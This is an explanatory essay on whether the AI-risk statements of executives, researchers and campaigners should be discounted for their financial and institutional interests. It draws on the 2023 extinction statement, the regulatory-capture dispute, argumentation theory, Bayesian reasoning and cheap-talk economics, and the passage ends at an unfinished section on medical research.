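# Should the views of prominent AI figures on risk be discounted for their financial and institutional interests?

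## What interests are at stake, and who accuses whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, executives, investors and campaigners disagree in public about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many of them have money, jobs or reputations that depend on which side the public believes. Warners say publicly that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, while skeptics say publicly that this risk is remote, unfounded or exaggerated. Most of the argument concerns extinction risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, which many writers call existential risk. The warners include the chief executives of several frontier AI companies, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models. It is unusual for manufacturers to say this about their own product, and their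 warnings have drawn suspicion from the start.

Skeptics of AI risk often say that those who warn about it exaggerate to win favourable regulation, investment or donations. Those who warn often reply that skeptics on industry salaries play down the danger. Each side is asking the audience to discount the other's statements, that is, to give them less weight as evidence because of the speaker's interests. A listener might give a chief executive's warning slightly less weight or disregard it entirely, but even disregarding it is different from treating it as evidence that the opposite is true.

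### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, the organisers kept the statement short because people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and because they wanted it to become common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously. The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal for a particular law.

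Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed. The first two names were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed. Many other signatories did not run AI companies, including the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a member of the US Congress and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

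The breadth of the list matters for the accusations that followed, because a motive such as wanting rules that suit OpenAI might explain Altman's signature but does not explain Hellman's or McKibben's.

In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The executives of the major AI companies did not back it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). They did later sign the statement on extinction risk, which committed them to nothing. Elon Musk supported the pause letter, and soon afterwards he was reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

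Critics questioned the executives' motives the same day. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz remarked that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated about a link to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times drew a comparison with Facebook, which had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. The newspaper also cited a column by Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quoted, thought the executives were raising a frightening threat to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias in the systems they already sold.

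In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) lists hype, distraction and regulatory capture as motives that commentators still attribute to the companies, with capture the most popular. Alexander rejects all three, arguing in part that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say it occurs when industry influence leads to policy outcomes that harm the public interest. By that definition, capture can produce rules too weak to restrain anybody, or rules so expensive to obey that only the largest firms survive. Skeptics usually have the second form in mind when they accuse people who warn about AI risk.

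The best-known version of the accusation comes from an exchange on X, reproduced by DailyAI, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. On 29 October 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist and a leading figure behind the March letter, wrote to LeCun that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and that they were attempting a regulatory capture of the AI industry.

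LeCun's argument concerned open models, which outsiders can download, run and alter; companies with closed models sell access and keep the models to themselves. NBC Chicago pointed out in *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* that Meta was among the largest companies releasing models openly. LeCun expected frightened governments to regulate open AI "out of existence", leaving a few companies from the US West Coast and China in control of the technology. Tangermann quotes him at more length in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, where he adds that people would come to rely on AI systems as the store of all human knowledge, and that such systems had to be open if everyone was to contribute to them.

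Yann LeCun accused the company leaders of running a campaign to ban open AI research, and said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the people lobbying for the ban.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and teaches at Stanford, made a similar charge to the *Australian Financial Review* that week. He said that certain large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists then used as a weapon. Business Insider reported that he was particularly worried about licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to build AI. LeCun shared the interview on 31 October, commenting that at least one big company was "not lying about AI existential risk". This goes well beyond an accusation of lobbying, because it implies that the others do not believe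 their own warnings.

Hassabis replied the same day in an interview with CNBC. He denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and the longer-term difficulty of keeping very capable systems under control and giving them the right goals. He argued that governments should start working on the third early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

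None of this gave outsiders much evidence about motives. A chief executive would deny seeking regulatory capture whether or not the charge was true. LeCun's accusation also suited his employer, which gave its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so. *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report published in The Star that December, described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that favoured them, and who wanted different rules depending on whether their models were open or closed.

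By the summer of 2026 the same disagreement had reached national policy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described three proposals made within two weeks in July. Hassabis wanted a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, argued for open models. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Each man's company could comfortably accept his proposal. One would expect that if interests had shaped the proposals, but also if these men had built their companies around what they already believed. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require, while startups and open-source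 developers would find it much harder to comply. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quoted the vice president in its headline.

### The opposite charge

People who warn about AI risk also accuse their opponents of having financial interests. In a July 2024 post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that arguments for speeding up AI research and not delaying its benefits often come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies "with a vested financial interest" in short-term profit. He explains this using the economic concept of an externality, a harm that a business leaves out of its calculations because it falls on other people. A company that keeps the profits from a risky technology while everybody shares the risk will rationally accept more risk than the public would. He draws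 a comparison with fossil fuel companies and the climate.

Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, quotes Hinton as saying on a podcast that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly", though he made an exception for Hassabis. Whereas LeCun and Ng thought companies were seeking regulation, Hinton said in remarks quoted by Fortune that the big companies were lobbying for less of it.

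Both camps cite the history of harmful industries, but to make different points. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls the cigarette executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer bad news by calling for more research. It argues that AI executives have a new strategy, which is to talk up existential danger instead. Bengio thinks the old pattern, in which a profitable industry neglects the harm it does, has never stopped.

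The two charges are compatible. One company may exaggerate the danger while another minimises it, and one company may do both before different audiences.

### Conflicts of interest and their kinds

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's money, job or loyalties could make their judgement less reliable, whether or not they do. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a stricter, two-part definition from the literature on professional ethics. The person must be in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf, as a doctor does for a patient, and they must have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. An interest may be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" with that tendency. A scientist who advises a government clearly meets the first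 condition, but someone posting on X meets it only loosely, to the extent that readers who cannot check the technical claims rely on the poster's judgement.

Bosten and Kleinberg say explicitly that having a conflict of interest does not show that anyone acted on it. They examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and counted any paper with at least one company-affiliated author as having a conflict. Just under 28 per cent of the papers from 2000 onward had one, and more than a third did in 2024.

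The most obvious interests are salary and equity. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although, according to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Most employees also have money at stake, but the amounts are less visible. People who are not paid by an AI company can have similar interests through their investments. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, an accelerator whose returns depend on the startups that heavy regulation would hurt. He told TheWrap, in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, that people warning about AI risk might be accidentally helping big technology firms. Board members have a duty to their company and often own shares in it.

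A founder also has to raise money. Page Hedley, whom OpenAI hired in 2017 as an adviser on policy and ethics, recalled that when he presented executives with a plan to avert an arms race among AI developers, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander takes Hedley's account from *The New Yorker*. Non-profits raise money too, in the form of grants. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, complained of "propaganda money" behind the warnings. Fortune (2025) linked the phrase to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Some of its members give priority to preventing existential catastrophes.

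Book sales and speaking fees reward people for taking a firm position on AI risk, whatever that position is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a year after Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*. Any of the four would find it awkward to change his mind while giving talks to promote his book.

Other interests are not financial, such as standing in a community. Bengio wrote in 2024 that people no longer systematically ridiculed talk of extreme risks, which implies that researchers who raised them earlier lost the respect of colleagues. Presumably someone who doubts such risks loses respect in a similar way among people who have organised their careers and friendships around preventing an AI catastrophe.

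Loyalty to one's life's work may be the hardest interest to see from outside. Bengio describes his own in an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had worked on AI since 1986. By the end of 2019 he had read Stuart Russell's book on losing control of superhuman machines and understood the argument, but he kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He changed his mind only after the release of ChatGPT, and found it painful because it meant asking whether work he was proud of might do great harm. Loyalty to a method can also involve a financial interest. LeCun's new venture, which Fortune (2026) described in January, is based on his conviction that models trained on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence.

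### Interests that point both ways

Knowing that someone has an interest does not tell us whether it would lead them to overstate or understate the risk. A frontier AI company gains when investors believe its models are powerful, and talk of danger can encourage that belief, but it loses when customers or regulators believe they are unsafe. In June 2026 the Trump administration cracked down on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, as can happen when officials take the danger seriously. A month later, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis predicted that companies would value the label "frontier" even though it would require them to undergo testing, because being tested means that a company matters.

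In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that as AI companies grew, their leaders had to answer to investors, lawyers and regulators. He suspects that the fear of regulation influenced them most. If the companies had ever needed doomsday talk to attract money and engineers, they no longer did.

An AI company would benefit most, across all its audiences, from the message that its models are extraordinarily capable and entirely under control. People who warn about AI risk contradict the claim of control, and some skeptics, including LeCun, contradict the claim of capability for language models. A general desire to sell AI therefore explains neither position. Anyone who attributes either one to money needs to name the audience and say what the speaker stands to gain from it.

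### Sincerity, bias and truth

The accusations run together three questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker is biased, and whether the claim is true.

Sincerity is a question of whether people believe what they say. LeCun denies that they do when he uses the word "lying", and so does Ng when he talks of companies creating fear. The relevant evidence is what a person said before there was anything to gain, what they say in private, and what they have given up. Hinton offered some on 31 October 2023, when he responded to Ng's charge by writing on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which he said did not fit a big-company conspiracy. He is right, at least in his own case, but his departure does not show what Altman believes.

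A sincere person can still be biased, because an interest may have shaped what they believe and not just what they say. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to consider this possibility. His own history supports his point, though a skeptic could reasonably ask why his biases would have ended in 2023. Evidence of sincerity does not help much in detecting this kind of bias. It would be more useful to know whether people with the interest judge differently from otherwise similar people without it, and how well their past judgements have held up.

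Interests can also distort public debate without corrupting anyone in it. TheWrap alleged in 2023 that companies with plenty to gain had made people warning about AI risk prominent, though those people may have reached their conclusions in good faith. If so, the public hears an unrepresentative selection of honest opinions, and questioning each speaker's motives would not reveal this.

Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them, so a warning repeated cynically for the sake of the share price may be true, and a disinterested scholar may be wrong. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) tries to separate the speakers' motives from the truth of their warnings. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that one cannot really trust anything the "self-interested billionaires" say,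 but that the public should believe them about the danger. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because if the executives' word is worth nothing, belief in the danger has to rest on something other than their warnings. Greer does want lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead, and to write rules that do not entrench the largest companies. That last demand is close to LeCun's, although Greer thinks the danger is real. Licensing could hand the market to a few firms even if every word of the 2023 statement is true, and legislators would then have to weigh the two harms against each other.

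## Is it a fallacy to doubt a claim because of who makes it?

When Tegmark wrote that snark and lobbying could not refute the arguments for existential risk, LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing the lobbying. Introductions to logic usually list this kind of reply as a fallacy, the argumentum ad hominem, which attacks the person instead of what the person has said. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes three forms that textbooks distinguish. The abusive form faults the opponent's character or intellect. The tu quoque ("you too") charges critics with doing what they criticise, as when someone asks why a company keeps building what its chief executive calls dangerous. The circumstantial form alleges "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind the opponent's position, and most of the accusations in the AI debate are of this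 kind.

Hitchcock denies that there is any such fallacy. Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg, thought that attacking the person who makes a claim is usually fallacious but is legitimate when the criticism bears on the point at issue, according to Scientific American. His view doesn't settle when a person's interests bear on the point, which depends on what the person has offered the listener.

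### Arguments and testimony

A listener who can check an argument's premises and inference doesn't need to trust the person making it. For example, a listener can check Bengio's argument about externalities by asking whether AI companies keep the profits, whether the harm would fall on other people, and whether it follows that the companies will take too much risk. The answers would be the same whoever made the argument, so Bengio's career and friendships don't affect how good it is.

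Doubting a claim because of who makes it can be reasonable when the claim is testimony rather than an argument. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent without giving any reasoning, listeners can only consider whether the researcher is well informed, honest and free of bias. Owning shares in an AI company is relevant to that judgment, so pointing it out is not a fallacy.

Most public statements about AI risk combine claims that outsiders can assess with claims that they can't. An executive may argue that the next generation of models needs regulation because the company's unreleased models already behave in alarming ways. Anyone can assess the inference, but only insiders know whether the premise is true. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric when a novice cannot tell whether it is true and exoteric when a novice can. A speaker's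 financial or institutional interest is a reason to doubt the esoteric premises of an argument, but not the exoteric premises or the step from premises to conclusion.

A speaker with something to gain can still build an argument entirely from true, checkable premises while leaving out the facts against it. Knowing about the interest does not weaken the argument, but it is a good reason to look for what was left out.

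People also use a speaker's interests to shut him out of the discussion altogether. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, describe what they call a situationally disqualifying attack, in which one party claims that the other's situation makes it inappropriate for him to hold a view or raise a criticism. An example would be "You work for Meta, so you have no business talking about open models." Even if the speaker's salary is a reason to put little trust in his word, he may have an argument, and nobody can tell without listening to it.

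People do not reliably judge the evidence for a claim separately from the person making it. *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* (Fradera, 2018) reports an experiment in which Ralph Barnes and his team at Montana State University showed about 500 undergraduates scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were obscure or invented so that the students would have no settled opinion about them. Attacks on the researcher could make students doubt a claim as much as attacks on its evidence, and allegations of past bad behaviour made a claim look suspect whether or not they were relevant to it. Someone who makes an accusation against a speaker in the AI debate can therefore expect it to make audiences doubt the speaker's claims even when it is irrelevant to them.

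### Two experts who disagree

Some philosophers hold that an assertion alone gives the hearer some reason to believe it, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Goldman observes that this principle does not help when two experts contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both. A newspaper reader faces this problem on learning that Hinton thinks AI may wipe out humanity and that LeCun thinks the idea is absurd.

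Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He argues that a novice may trust one expert more than a rival if the novice has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no evidence that the first expert is, and no other basis for preferring either. The AI debate seldom meets these conditions, because there is usually some other basis for a preference, and Goldman himself remarks that both experts often have compromising interests.

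He also notes that information about interests is among the easiest for a novice to get. Anyone can find out in a minute that LeCun worked for Meta, but very few people can judge his opinion about the limits of language models. This is probably one reason motives take up so much of the public argument about AI.

The other kinds of evidence also have limits. When one side in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman accepts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first side has greater expertise. But fluency is a poor guide, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check. Only experts can assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe when it is made, but on the day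 anyone there can check it by looking up. Nobody will be able to score predictions of human extinction this way, although the same people have made many smaller predictions about AI that can be checked.

Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field than about one person's money, because novices struggle to detect it. Members of a research community that competes for funds may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and asking a second member to confirm the first one's claim will not expose the habit. He was not writing about AI, but the worry applies equally to researchers whose grants depend on AI looking dangerous and to those whose grants depend on it looking promising. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is even more pessimistic about novices. It grants that they have no hope of settling the technical issue themselves,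 but argues that assessing the experts will not reliably lead them to a better justified judgement either.

### How much less weight?

We can use probability theory, but not logic alone, to work out how far to discount a speaker. Cook (2011) argues in *Bad logic, but good statistics* that an unreliable speaker may well be right, but the unreliability raises the chance that the statement is false. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address the reliability of the source, while a Bayesian approach can take it into account. In 2012, Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen tested the idea quantitatively, using the argument that a proposal must be bad because Hitler favoured it. People's judgements of how convincing this argument was came close to what Bayes' rule prescribed.

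Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the thing stated is true than if it is false. With D for "the danger is real" and S for the speaker's statement, the rule reads

P(D | S) / P(not D | S) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(S | D) / P(S | not D)]

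Suppose a listener gives a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert, with nothing to gain or lose, would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other speakers. All the inputs are made up to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured them for any real person.

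| Speaker and statement | Probability of the statement if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert warns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| Expert who gains by warning warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Expert who loses by warning warns | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |
| Disinterested expert reassures | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
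| Expert who gains by reassuring reassures | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 6.9% |

The expert who gains by warning is slightly more likely than the disinterested one to speak up about a real danger. The warning is weaker evidence only because this expert would so often have given it even if there were no danger. Similarly, the expert who gains by reassuring would do so six times out of ten even if the danger were real, so the reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only 6.9 per cent. A disinterested expert's reassurance would have lowered it to 2.4 per cent.

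Suppose now that the speaker would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener, having fully discounted the warning, stays at 10 per cent. The warning could push the listener below 10 per cent only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was one. A wish for investment or favourable rules would not have that effect. The speaker would have to advertise imaginary dangers and hide real ones. Bender charges that executives talk about extinction to distract people from data theft and bias, so the dangers she thinks they are hiding are different from the one they warn about. If she is right, their warnings are no evidence that extinction is likely, but they also give no reason to think it less likely than before.

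Learning about an interest can lower a belief a great deal. A listener who thought the expert was disinterested and raised their estimate of the danger to 47 per cent has to lower it to 14 per cent on discovering the expert's shares. This only reverses most of the earlier increase, though it can feel like evidence against the danger. The same applies to Cook's remark. An unreliable source's statement is more likely to be false than the same statement from a reliable source, but no more likely to be false than it was before anybody spoke.

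### Statements against interest and costly signals

The most persuasive speaker in the table is the one who stands to lose by warning. A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it, and the usual reasoning is that nobody would make such a statement without good grounds. This makes a warning more persuasive only if the prospect of loss discourages unfounded warnings more than well-founded ones, as it would if the speaker kept quiet unless the evidence was strong. In the table, it cuts true warnings from 0.8 to 0.5 and false ones from 0.1 to 0.02, which raises the ratio between them from 8 to 25. If it had halved both, the ratio would still have been 8, and the warning would have been no stronger evidence than a disinterested expert's.

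The same speaker can provide weak evidence when a statement serves their interests and strong evidence when it goes against them. Suppose that the expert who gains by warning must either warn or reassure. The expert then reassures with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. Hearing that reassurance lowers the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, almost as far as reassurance from a disinterested expert would. So it makes little sense to label a person permanently untrustworthy. An AI safety campaigner who says that a particular alarm is unfounded deserves a good deal of attention, and so does an industry skeptic who says that an alarm is justified.

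A costly signal is an act that shows belief because someone without the belief would be unlikely to do it. The standard example in the AI debate is giving up pay or equity in order to speak freely. Such an act is direct evidence of sincerity, but only indirect evidence of danger. Suppose that an employee comes to believe in the danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not, and that one in five believers would resign over it, compared with one in a hundred non-believers. A resignation then multiplies the odds that the employee believes in the danger by 20, but multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only about 5.6, because the employee may be sincere and wrong. Even a sacrifice that no non-believer would make could not raise the second figure above 8, unless believers with stronger evidence were more likely to make it.

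Real speakers are often hard to place in a single row of the table. A chief executive who warns of AI risk may please investors and alarm customers. Critics of the companies put this executive in the second row and admirers put him in the third, and the gap between 14 and 74 per cent comes entirely from that choice. Choosing between the rows requires evidence that Bayes' rule cannot supply, about what the company gained and lost from such statements and what its leader expected to gain or lose by making them.

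### Many speakers, one interest

Likelihood ratios multiply when speakers reach their opinions independently. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good preferred a scale on which evidence adds. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn't agree must be a Marxist!* explains that a likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of one ban on this scale. A deciban is a tenth of a ban. The disinterested expert's warning weighs about 9 decibans and the warning of the expert who gains by it about 1.8, so it would take five independent warnings from interested experts to come near the weight of a single disinterested one. If such warnings were fully discounted, they would add no weight, however many there were.

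But colleagues are seldom independent. Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. If X and Y both believe a claim, their combined likelihood ratio is X's ratio multiplied by a second factor. This factor is the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. A blind follower agrees in either case, so the factor is 1 and Y's belief adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with a probability of only 0.8 or 0.4, as long as that probability is the same whether the claim is true or false.

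A shared interest can produce something similar without a guru. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a company's staff speak freely, in which case each behaves like the disinterested expert in the table, or that company loyalty makes them all warn whether or not the danger is real. One employee's warning then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the listener's probability of danger from 10 to 15 per cent. If ten employees all warn, the combined ratio is only 1.1 and the probability rises from 10 to just 11 per cent, whereas ten warnings from experts the listener knew to be disinterested and independent would have put the danger beyond doubt. Ten employees speaking freely would probably have disagreed a little even about a real danger, so their unanimity suggests that they are warning out of loyalty.

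In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that simply counting heads is often a bad idea, but he thinks Goldman went too far. He rejects the principle that opinions which are not independent can never add weight, and says Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If people choose their guru carefully, the number who choose him is some evidence that he knows what he is talking about. A student who picks Bengio or LeCun as a supervisor has perhaps made such a judgement, though students also choose supervisors who can help them find jobs.

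The chief executives of three rival AI companies signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. They share an interest in being seen as the makers of a powerful technology, so their three signatures provide less than three times the evidence of one. Hellman and McKibben do not share that interest, but they may have been influenced by the same few books and conversations as everyone else on the list. Goldman notes that people who work in the same intellectual field very commonly share influences. The same caution applies to a list of skeptics who all take their view of language models from LeCun.

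### What an interested adviser can convey

So far we have taken the probabilities as given. Economists have asked where they come from, by working out what a speaker would say if they knew the listener was aware of their interest. The founding paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studies an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call the message cheap talk because it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. A chief executive's remark in an interview is fairly close to this.

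For example, suppose that the danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 1, and that a government wants its precautions to match the danger exactly. Its adviser knows the true level but always wants 0.1 more precaution than the government does. If the government believed her reports, she would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If it always subtracted 0.1, she would report 0.6. No fixed correction can work, because the adviser will change her report to offset it.

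The adviser can still convey some information. The formula in Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), gives two messages that she would have no reason to fake: "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. A government that hears "low" sets precautions at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one that hears "high" sets them at 0.65. If the true danger is exactly 0.3, she wants precautions at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 she prefers the precautions that follow "low", and above it she prefers those that follow "high", so she tells the truth. If she wanted only 0.05 more than the government did, she could send three distinct messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, but if she wanted 0.25 more, she could convey nothing.

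Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, communication always takes this form of coarse categories, and that it can be more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands. Wolitzky notes that talk conveys nothing useful when the parties' interests are completely opposed. It also conveys nothing useful when the speaker wants the listener to do one particular thing whatever the facts are.

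If speakers in the AI debate are as calculating as the model assumes, a precise figure from someone with a known leaning may carry no more information than a vague word, so a listener should not make much of the difference between one executive's 10 per cent and another's 25. The categories would also be wider at the end towards which the speaker leans, so an alarm-prone adviser could draw finer distinctions among small dangers than among large ones. Wolitzky's notes include a related idea from later work, that a sender with an upward bias should be able to "confess" credibly that the truth is at the very bottom of the scale, which is a formal counterpart of the statement against interest. Real speakers are presumably less calculating, since many people dislike lying, and they may convey more than the model allows.

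### When rivals expose each other

Governments usually hear from more than one adviser, including OpenAI, Meta and campaigners. People often hope that the truth will come out when interested parties argue against each other, as it is supposed to in court. *Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists advice from additional experts as one remedy for a biased expert.

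With cheap talk, the remedy can depend on threats. Wolitzky describes a case in which a receiver gets the whole truth from two senders by threatening to do something they both hate if their reports differ. It is hard to see what both sides would hate in AI policy. Most skeptics would be content if a legislature responded to disagreement by doing nothing, and many warners would be content if it responded with strict licensing.

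In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1985) considered a more hopeful setting, in which the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A company might decline to publish a safety test, but could not publish a false result without being found out. Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want and which evidence matters may not need competition. If a company that profits from a clean record publishes seven of eight test results, a regulator of this kind assumes the worst about the eighth, so the company does better to publish it unless it really is the worst.

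A naive or poorly informed decision maker cannot do this, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among informants does not generally make up for it. Competition can be enough if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will want to reveal what the other wants to hide. In many other settings, the decision maker needs both competing informants and sophisticated skepticism toward all of them.

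The AI industry fits the favourable case only in part. Makers of open and closed models have opposed interests over licensing, and each side has good reason to publicise the other's lobbying. But both want customers to believe that their products are safe, so neither can be relied on to speak up about the other's safety problems. The evidence is also unevenly spread. A campaigner who suspects that a company's unreleased model is dangerous usually has no access to it, and so cannot produce the result that the company has left out. Above all, much of the dispute concerns systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has verifiable evidence about how they will behave, so rivalry cannot bring any to light, and the parties can only make claims that cannot yet be checked.

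### Nobody knows the numbers

The obvious objection to this calculation is that no one knows how likely Altman would have been to sign the 2023 statement if the danger were not real. On this view, someone who already distrusts him will put the probability at 0.9, someone who admires him will put it at 0.1, and applying Bayes' rule will only make each person's existing prejudice look exact.

The objection is sound as a warning against false precision, but a listener who doesn't know the exact figures can still draw some conclusions. Suppose a speaker would warn of a real danger with probability 0.9, and would give the same warning when there was no danger with a probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A listener who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent before the warning should put it between 10 and 50 per cent afterwards. If the probability of a false alarm is 0.3, the answer is 25 per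 cent. This range is too wide to be much use for setting policy, but it rules out the popular reactions of treating the warning as evidence that there is no danger, and of taking it at full strength while believing that the speaker would often have given it anyway.

We can also tell which way to adjust without exact figures. If an interest raises the probability of a false warning proportionally more than that of a true one, the warning is weaker evidence. Refusing to adjust is also a guess, namely that the interest has no effect. People can estimate the typical size of the effect from studies in medicine and other fields that compare the conclusions of experts with and without a stake.

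However, the reply assumes that the listener knows which claims serve the speaker's interests, and the two sides dispute this for leaders of AI companies. A listener who cannot tell whether a warning helps or hurts the person giving it does not know whether to give it less weight or more. In that case, it is reasonable to give the testimony moderate weight and rely more on arguments that anyone can check.

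## What do other fields show about interests and expert judgement?

Nobody has measured how often an AI executive would warn of a danger that did not exist, but researchers have spent decades measuring comparable things in drug companies, courtrooms and investment banks. Their results give a rough idea of how much an interest shifts an expert's conclusions and how well audiences adjust for it.

### Company money in medical research

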